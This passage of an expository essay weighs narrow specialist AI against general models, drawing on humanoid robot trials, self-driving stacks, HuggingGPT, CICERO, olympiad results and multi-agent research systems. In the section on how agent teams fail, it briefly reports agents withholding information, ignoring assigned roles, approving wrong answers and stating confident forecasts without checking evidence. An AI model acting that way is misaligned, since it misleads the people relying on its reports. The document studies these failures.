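| Making a bed | Pillows and top corners in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

This is an unusually well-controlled comparison for a company test. The architecture was the same in both columns, so it cannot explain the gap. Broad experience raised the success rate almost sevenfold. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, so most of that experience came from other activities. The vision-language model that Helix 02 started from was not necessary for this result, because Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned from Index alone.

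The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, using examples from other places. The version that folds towels is close to a narrow AI, since it needs retraining before it can make a bed. The robots therefore ran specialists that engineers had made from a broad base model. This takes fewer resources than training each specialist from nothing, and Fox reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much data for a chore as a comparable Helix 02 behaviour. But someone at Figure still had to choose each chore and collect the data for it.

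极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports criticism from two competitors. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, took the same numbers as proof that systems trained by imitation do not generalise. That goes too far, because the jump from 8% to 56% shows substantial transfer. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because a household robot has to be reliable as well as adaptable.

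Some of the unreliability comes from the length of the chores. If every toy is equally likely to end up in the basket, and the toys do not affect one another, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 means about a 94% chance for each one:

0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.42

The same reasoning gives a success rate of about 89% for each towel. Sunday Robotics reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding a single garment, or 99.1%, which would be about 96% for four in a row. The tasks and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Figure's robot made errors too often even on single items.

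Figure expects more data to help. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell steadily. Figure could closely forecast the fourth model's error from those of the first three. But this error is not a measure of the robot's success rate, and 极客公园 treats whether that rate will keep rising as an open question.

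Independent tests are scarcer and cover older models. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran an early Physical Intelligence model on their own robot arm in more than 300 trials. It got about 42% of the way through a task on average, but less than 10% of the way when the task involved a coffee machine. In the BEHAVIOR challenge that year, teams controlled a simulated robot in 50 household tasks. The winners adapted π0.5 using demonstrations of all 50 tasks and scored 26%, with credit for partial success. These results are not comparable with Figure's, and newer models would probably do better, but they suggest that company demonstrations make the systems look more capable than they are.

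In late 2026, customers still have to help robots learn new jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload examples of their own task, retrain the latest model on them and run the result over the internet. The company says that starting with a broad model reduces the data needed. For the borrowed pressure cooker, this would mean first recording someone locking the lid.

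### The classic driving stack

Self-driving cars provide a longer record of what happens when engineers divide a task among separate parts. The classic driving stack has four modules:

- **Perception** turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects.
- **Prediction** estimates where each object will go next.
- **Planning** chooses a path for the next few seconds.
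- **Control** works the steering, accelerator and brakes to follow that path.

Planning and control are layers in the proposal's sense, because the planner sets a goal for the controller. Perception and prediction mostly supply information. But all four systems are narrow, and engineers decide what passes between them.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software dropped the record of her earlier positions, so it had no history to use in predicting that she was steadily crossing the car's path. Other causes included a safety driver who was not watching the road.

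Even a correct label can leave out something important. Suppose the perception system assigns a 90% probability that a shape on the road is a plastic bag and 10% that it is a crouching child. If it passes on only the more likely label, the planner will steer the car over the shape. Engineers can fix this case by passing on both probabilities, but the planner may also need other information, such as that the child is looking at a ball or that the driver ahead is waving. Engineers cannot list everything that might matter, which is the difficulty Fodor described for modules in the mind.

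Errors also build up from one module to the next, as a router's misses do over several steps. Training the perception module by itself does not solve this, because a missed leaf and a missed child count as the same kind of error. End-to-end training scores the modules on how the car drives, so the mistakes that cause bad driving count most.

Engineers can keep separate modules and still train them together. In 2023 researchers in Shanghai introduced UniAD, which has separate parts for tracking objects, mapping the road and predicting motion, all trained together to plan well. On recorded drives, its planned paths had about half the error of those from an earlier end-to-end system. However, other researchers got similar scores from a simple network that received little more than the car's own recent motion as input. Recorded drives are an easy test because continuing as before is usually right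 and the other cars cannot react to a mistake.

### Tesla, Wayve and Waymo

Tesla made the most visible switch. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached many owners in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving with a neural network trained on video of people driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, has argued that the borders between perception, prediction and planning are hard to define. He gives the example of a flock of birds in the road. A driver can tell whether the birds mean to cross or stay put, but it would be hard to define a message that passes this to the planner. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Tesla owners still had to supervise the software in their own cars.

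The British company Wayve has relied on end-to-end learning since its founding in 2017. In 2025 it reported test drives in hundreds of cities, many of them new to its system. It sells its software to carmakers instead of running its own taxis. By early 2026, Nissan planned to put the software in cars from the 2027 financial year, and Wayve and Uber were preparing a driverless trial in London.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the largest driverless service of the three. In February 2026 it reported about 400,000 paid rides a week in US cities. It started with a modular stack and has gradually joined the parts. Waymo said in December 2025 that training signals can now pass through its whole driving model, but that the model still represents objects and roads in a form engineers can read. One part processes sensor data quickly, and a slower vision-language model, which Waymo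 trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning car. A separate system checks the planned path before the car follows it.

Comparing the three companies is not a controlled experiment, because Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps while Tesla depends on cameras, and they operate in different places with different amounts of supervision. Neither Waymo's lead in driverless rides nor Tesla's progress since 2024 therefore proves whether keeping or removing readable borders makes cars safer. But companies with very different equipment have all moved towards joint training, which is better evidence for that approach than any one company's success.

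### Why engineers keep some modules

A separate check can catch mistakes that the main system makes. Suppose that two perception systems each miss one hazard in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard only once in 100 million:

(1/10,000) × (1/10,000) = 1/100,000,000

The benefit shrinks quickly if the two systems share weaknesses. If 1% of each system's misses come from a common cause, such as low sun, about one hazard in a million will get past both. Two networks trained together on the same data are likely to share more weaknesses, which is a good reason to train a safety check separately from the system it checks.

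Modules also make faults easier to find. If a car brakes for a shadow, an engineer can check whether the perception module's list of objects included a pedestrian. In a single network, the fault may be spread over millions of parameters, and retraining the network to remove it may change how the car behaves in other situations. Tesla partly addresses this by having its network also produce readable descriptions of the car's surroundings. Even a known fault can be hard to fix. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, but the school district reported further violations afterwards.

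In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, a public competition in which simulated traffic responded to the car, a planner that relied mainly on simple hand-written rules beat learned ones. However, the organisers gave every planner an accurate list of the surrounding objects, so the competition did not test how planners cope with the loss of information that usually occurs in perception.

### Which borders have lasted

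Helix, GR00T and Waymo's driving model all have fast layers under slow ones. This arrangement is likely to remain for as long as large networks respond too slowly to correct a stumble or a skid. Even a car with a single driving network has separate fast controllers for its anti-lock brakes. With faster chips, though, large models may be able to do some of the fast layers' jobs in a few years.

Engineers have reduced the separation between narrow parts most where they had to guess what information the next part would need. Walking and handling objects affect each other continuously, and a planner may need any detail that the perception system detects. In both cases, training the parts together let the system learn what to pass on.

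But the trend is not universal. Figure trained System 0 apart from the rest, which was practical because a target for the robot's joints is a simple, complete message. Nvidia and Physical Intelligence limited how much they trained the layers together, to preserve what their vision-language models had already learned, and Waymo checks its planned paths separately. Google's planner and VLA communicated in words, which also lets people read the plan.

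System 0 is the best example here of what the layered proposal recommends, a narrow learner that engineers finished separately and put under a more capable one. It improves the robot's balance and makes its movement smoother. It does not help the robot decide what to do with an unfamiliar appliance. In all these designs, a part that learned from a much wider range of experience makes such decisions.

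## Language models directing specialist tools and agents

In a software stack, a language model usually reads the request, breaks it into subtasks, and passes each one to a tool or another agent. Designers divide the work because a specialist may be cheaper or more accurate, or because several agents can work at once. They rarely need a fast reflex layer, because software has no body to balance.

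### HuggingGPT and CICERO

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, connected ChatGPT to the models that developers share on the website Hugging Face. Many of these do a single job, such as finding the objects in a photograph or reading a text aloud. ChatGPT handled each request in four stages:

1. Break the request into subtasks and put them in order.
2. Choose a model for each subtask by reading the models' descriptions.
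3. Run the chosen models.
4. Combine their results into an answer.

In one example, a user supplies a picture of a boy and asks for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, with a spoken description. ChatGPT has to call a pose detector, an image generator that accepts a pose, a captioning model and a speech model, in that order. None of these specialists can interpret the whole request, but the system can combine them in orders nobody programmed, and it can use a new specialist once someone has written a description of it. That makes it far more flexible than the ten thousand frozen specialists. The flexibility comes from ChatGPT, which could already break up an unfamiliar request before anyone connected it to other models.

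CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, is closer to the layered proposal because its designers prepared both of its main parts for one game, Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues joined a planning module to a language model further trained on messages from earlier games. The planning module used the board and the conversations to predict the other players' moves, then chose CICERO's own. It passed the intended moves to the language model, which wrote messages to win support for them.

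CICERO, which combined a language model with a planner, scored more than twice the human average over 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. Meta adds that it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Neither part could do this alone, but the combination showed no sign of generality beyond Diplomacy. It could not play chess or plan a meal, because its planner considered only Diplomacy moves and its language model had learned to talk about them.

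### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) offers something like a natural experiment. It gives contestants six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of 4.5 hours. Google DeepMind attempted it with specialised systems in 2024 and with a version of its general model, Gemini, in 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
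| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Standard | Silver, one point short of gold | Gold |
| Input | Formal statements that people had translated | The official problem texts |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for the others | Within the contest's time limit |

AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a version of Gemini first translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and disproofs, and learned from each success with the same method an earlier system, AlphaZero, had used to master chess and Go. During the contest it kept training on variations of the problems until it found complete solutions. It solved two algebra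 problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest's six problems, which only five human contestants solved.

AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a program that derives the consequences of a geometric diagram. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it added a useful point to the diagram and solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither AlphaGeometry 2 nor AlphaProof, the system used alongside it, solved the two combinatorics problems.

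Deep Think needed no translation and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, after exploring several possible solutions in parallel and combining them. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35 in 2025. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the model used no internet connection or other tools.

The comparison favours the general models, but it is not a controlled one, because the problems changed and AI advanced for a year between the two contests. The specialised systems also relied partly on Gemini, which supplied AlphaProof's translated problems and the basis of AlphaGeometry 2's language model. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Deep Think received further training on theorem proving, a collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints about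 IMO problems. *MathArena* (2025) tested other general models on the 2025 problems, and none reached 40%. The results therefore show how quickly a broad model with some specialised training can overtake specialists, but they do not show that breadth alone was enough in 2025.

By July 2026 the International Mathematical Olympiad had become too easy to show whether directing specialist tools helps a model. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, reports that an agent Huawei designed for the contest also scored 42. It turned each problem into a formal representation and called tools for algebra and geometric drawing. A perfect score was therefore possible with or without such a design.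 Specialised training did not guarantee one, since the olympiad-trained system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff.

Coding contests give a closer measure of what extra specialisation adds. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) tests a system on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics with and without adaptations for that contest. The system scored 535.4 with them and averaged 521.7 over five runs of the team's standard procedure for coding problems. Both figures are above the best human score of 498.3. The standard runs ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the adaptations may have added nothing.

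### When teams of agents gain

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a system in which a lead agent plans a search and several subagents carry it out in parallel. It reports that this team outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent scored 40%, the team would score about 76%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

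Much of this advantage probably came from doing more work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's teams used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times). A fair comparison would let the single agent search for longer too.

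Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made such a comparison. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, with the same tools, instructions and computation for single agents and teams. The results depended heavily on the task. The last column of the table applies their relative changes to an imaginary single agent that completes 40 tasks out of 100:

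| Type of task | Change with a team | Tasks the team would complete |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a central coordinator | +80.8% | 72 |
| Web browsing, with agents that message one another directly | +9.2% | 44 |
| Planning a sequence of dependent steps | −39% to −70% | 12 to 24 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can study a company's sales while another studies its debts. In the planning task, each step changes which steps are possible next, so every agent needs to know everything that has happened. A single agent has this full history, but agents in a team have to compress it into messages, which lose detail, and each has only a share of the computation. Anthropic likewise found that teams of agents are poorly suited to most coding, because the parts of a program depend on one another.

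Teams also became less useful as single agents improved. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. The leading models have improved much since that study, so single agents probably now exceed this threshold on more tasks. But the threshold is an average tendency, and the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model did correctly predict the best team structure in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues held back for testing.

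Later work on reading and reasoning found less benefit from teams of agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) used questions that require a chain of facts, such as where a particular film's director was born. It compared one agent with five team designs, including debates and teams that split the question into parts, and gave each the same number of tokens for thinking. The single agent did as well as the teams or better, with models from three families. Teams became competitive only when the single agent had trouble using the information it was given.

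Adding more agents is also worthwhile only up to a point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents that built applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, coordination overhead outweighed the savings.

### How teams fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues studied why such teams go wrong. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts that they examined more than 1,600 records of teams at work, from seven software frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups:

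- **Poor design:** an agent ignores its instructions or its assigned role, for example.
- **Poor coordination:** an agent withholds information, ignores what another agent reports, or goes ahead with an ambiguous task without asking.
- **Poor checking:** the team stops too early or approves a wrong answer.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two teams of agents that forecast events for prediction markets. In one, the agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

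A coordinator can catch some of these errors. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently, but only 4.4 times when a central agent checked the results before combining them. In an early version of their study, summarised in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Cemri and colleagues, however, tried clearer roles and better coordination and found them insufficient. They doubted that better models would be enough either, and compared the teams to organisations of capable people with a flawed structure.

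Anthropic's early teams of agents had similar problems. The lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. When it gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others investigated the same current supply chains. Anthropic reduced these errors by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, clear boundaries and a format for its answer. A layer in the dinner robot has to pass down much the same information with a subgoal.

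### Teams made of one general model

Most of these teams, like those in the patchwork AGI hypothesis, provide little evidence about joining narrow systems, because their members are not narrow. In Anthropic's experiment, the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4. A subagent assigned to search for board members could also write a poem or debug a program. The agents in the planner-and-actor experiments were likewise general models with narrow assignments.

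If a team of general models beats one general model, the gain may come from extra computation, parallel work, separate memories or an independent check. These are good reasons to build teams, and some may apply to narrow systems too. But such a result does not show that a team without any general member would work.

HuggingGPT is better evidence because its specialist models were narrow, although the language model directing them was not. A direct test of the layered proposal has to show whether the generality came from the specialists or from the language model.

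### A swap test

One way to test this is to replace the director and the specialists in turn. Suppose a kitchen assistant has a general language model directing four specialists: a photo text reader, a translator, a calculator and a speech program. The owner photographs the pressure cooker's Portuguese manual and asks when to start the stew.

The director sends the photograph to the text reader and the text to the translator. The translation gives 15 minutes for the cooker to build up pressure, 35 minutes for the beef to cook, and 20 minutes for the pressure to fall. The director then has the calculator subtract these 70 minutes from seven o'clock, and the speech program announces that the stew must start by 5:50.

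For the director swap, engineers replace the language model with a narrow router that sorts requests into 20 fixed types and runs a fixed sequence of specialists for each. Most of the photographs it was trained on showed recipes, so it treats the manual as a recipe and reads out a list of safety warnings. For the specialist swap, engineers keep the original director but have a general model do the reading, translating, arithmetic and speaking.

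The test would run all four combinations on routine requests and on unfamiliar ones that users made after the engineers had finished the router. These invented results show one possible outcome:

| Director | Workers | Success on routine requests | Success on unfamiliar requests | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Specialists | 96% | 70% | 5 cents |
| Narrow router | Specialists | 94% | 12% | 1 cent |
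| General model | General model | 95% | 72% | 20 cents |
| Narrow router | General model | 95% | 65% | 16 cents |

In this case, replacing the director lowers accuracy by only two points on routine requests but by 58 on unfamiliar ones. Replacing the specialists barely lowers accuracy but quadruples the price. The last row shows that a general worker can make up for a poor router, because it can read the manual properly even if the router has mislabelled it. The generality would therefore come from the general model, wherever it is in the system, and the specialists would mainly save money.

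The proposal would gain support if the narrow router and the specialists together managed 65% of the unfamiliar requests, because a collection of narrow parts would have handled work that nobody had prepared it for. It would also gain support if the success rate fell sharply when the general model replaced the specialists, because the specialists would then be supplying abilities that the general model lacked. A fair test would also let engineers train the router on as many examples as they could reasonably collect, since a narrow system can perform badly simply because it was built carelessly.

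### The nearest existing tests

No published study appears to have made both swaps on one system. HuggingGPT came close to the director swap by testing different language models as the director on 130 requests. Human judges found that the system fulfilled about 63% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 16% with Vicuna-13B and 7% with Alpaca-13B. The available specialists were the same, so the large gap came from the director. But Vicuna and Alpaca were weaker general models rather than narrow routers, and they may have failed partly because they could not follow HuggingGPT's strict format.

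*MonoScale* (2026) describes a team of ten agents that failed a task even though it had every tool it needed. The team had to identify a material from a microscope image in a scientific paper, but its router kept assigning the work to an agent that searched text. The team succeeded after the router learned from practice tasks that another agent could read images inside a paper. This is a single case, but it is a clear example of the routing problem.

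Google's olympiad results give a rough comparison between specialist systems and a general model. Its score rose by seven points when it replaced AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 with one general model, though it changed much else at the same time.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes a model from its harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. It tested five models on the 2026 IMO problems in several harnesses. Moving from the provider's own coding agent to AutoFyn raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.0 points and GLM 5.2's by 11.3, from 20.7 to 32.0. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both harnesses. A good harness helped a model use its abilities more fully, but none of the weaker models solved Problem 3, the hardest, in any of their 18 runs across the two harnesses.

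A harness can matter much more on other tasks. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow with separate sessions for solving problems, reviewing solutions, storing what the system has learned and verifying the result. It solved 251 of the 304 problems in Lean-Eval, a test of formal proofs, compared with an official score of 112 for GPT-5.6. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) draws on a range of such systems to argue that once models are capable enough, further progress on long tasks depends increasingly on the software around them.

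That is a strong argument for paying attention to how a system's parts work together, and supporters of the layered stack can fairly use it. It does not support making the parts narrow. General models run the sessions that solve and review, and the harness works only if those models are capable enough to understand one another's notes.

### What general models still hand to specialists

The general models of late 2026 need less help with sums and chess moves than ChatGPT did in 2023, but they still use specialist tools, for several reasons.

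Language models benefit from handing arithmetic to a program mainly because the program uses less computation and is more reliable. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations for every token it writes, while a processor can multiply two eight-digit numbers in one operation. A program gives the same answer every time, which matters when an agent has to add up ten thousand invoices.

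Search gives the model information it cannot otherwise have, such as today's train times or the contents of a company's files, but choosing where to search still takes judgement. Anthropic notes that an agent will fail if it searches the web for something that exists only in the company's Slack messages, and that a bad tool description can lead it to take the wrong approach.

Chess engines and protein models are narrow AIs in the full sense. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, far more than a language model could describe in words, so an agent that needs the best move has good reason to use it. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 known protein structures to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It outputs coordinates for the protein's atoms, which a model trained mostly on text is poorly suited to calculating. Replacing specialists like these with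 a general model would probably reduce performance the most. A general model can decide which protein to study and what to do with the predicted shape, but it would lose accuracy if it had to predict the shape itself.

Proof checkers such as Lean can independently check the model's work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated the proofs into Lean. Lean can check that every step follows, but not whether the result is new, and one of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

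Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. The system in *Magenta* (2026) has another judge that compares the original problem and the model's informal reasoning with the Lean version, and rejects the solution if part of the argument is missing. Lean is almost perfectly reliable at checking proofs, but something with a broader understanding has to make sure it is checking the right thing.

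A specialist checker is not always necessary. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, writes, checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, it solved four open ones without human help.

General models can also improve and build the tools they use. Anthropic had an agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description, and later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A coding agent can also write a small program for a calculation it expects to repeat, such as working out when to start a stew. The program is as narrow as any specialist in the layered proposal, but no engineer had to foresee the need for it.
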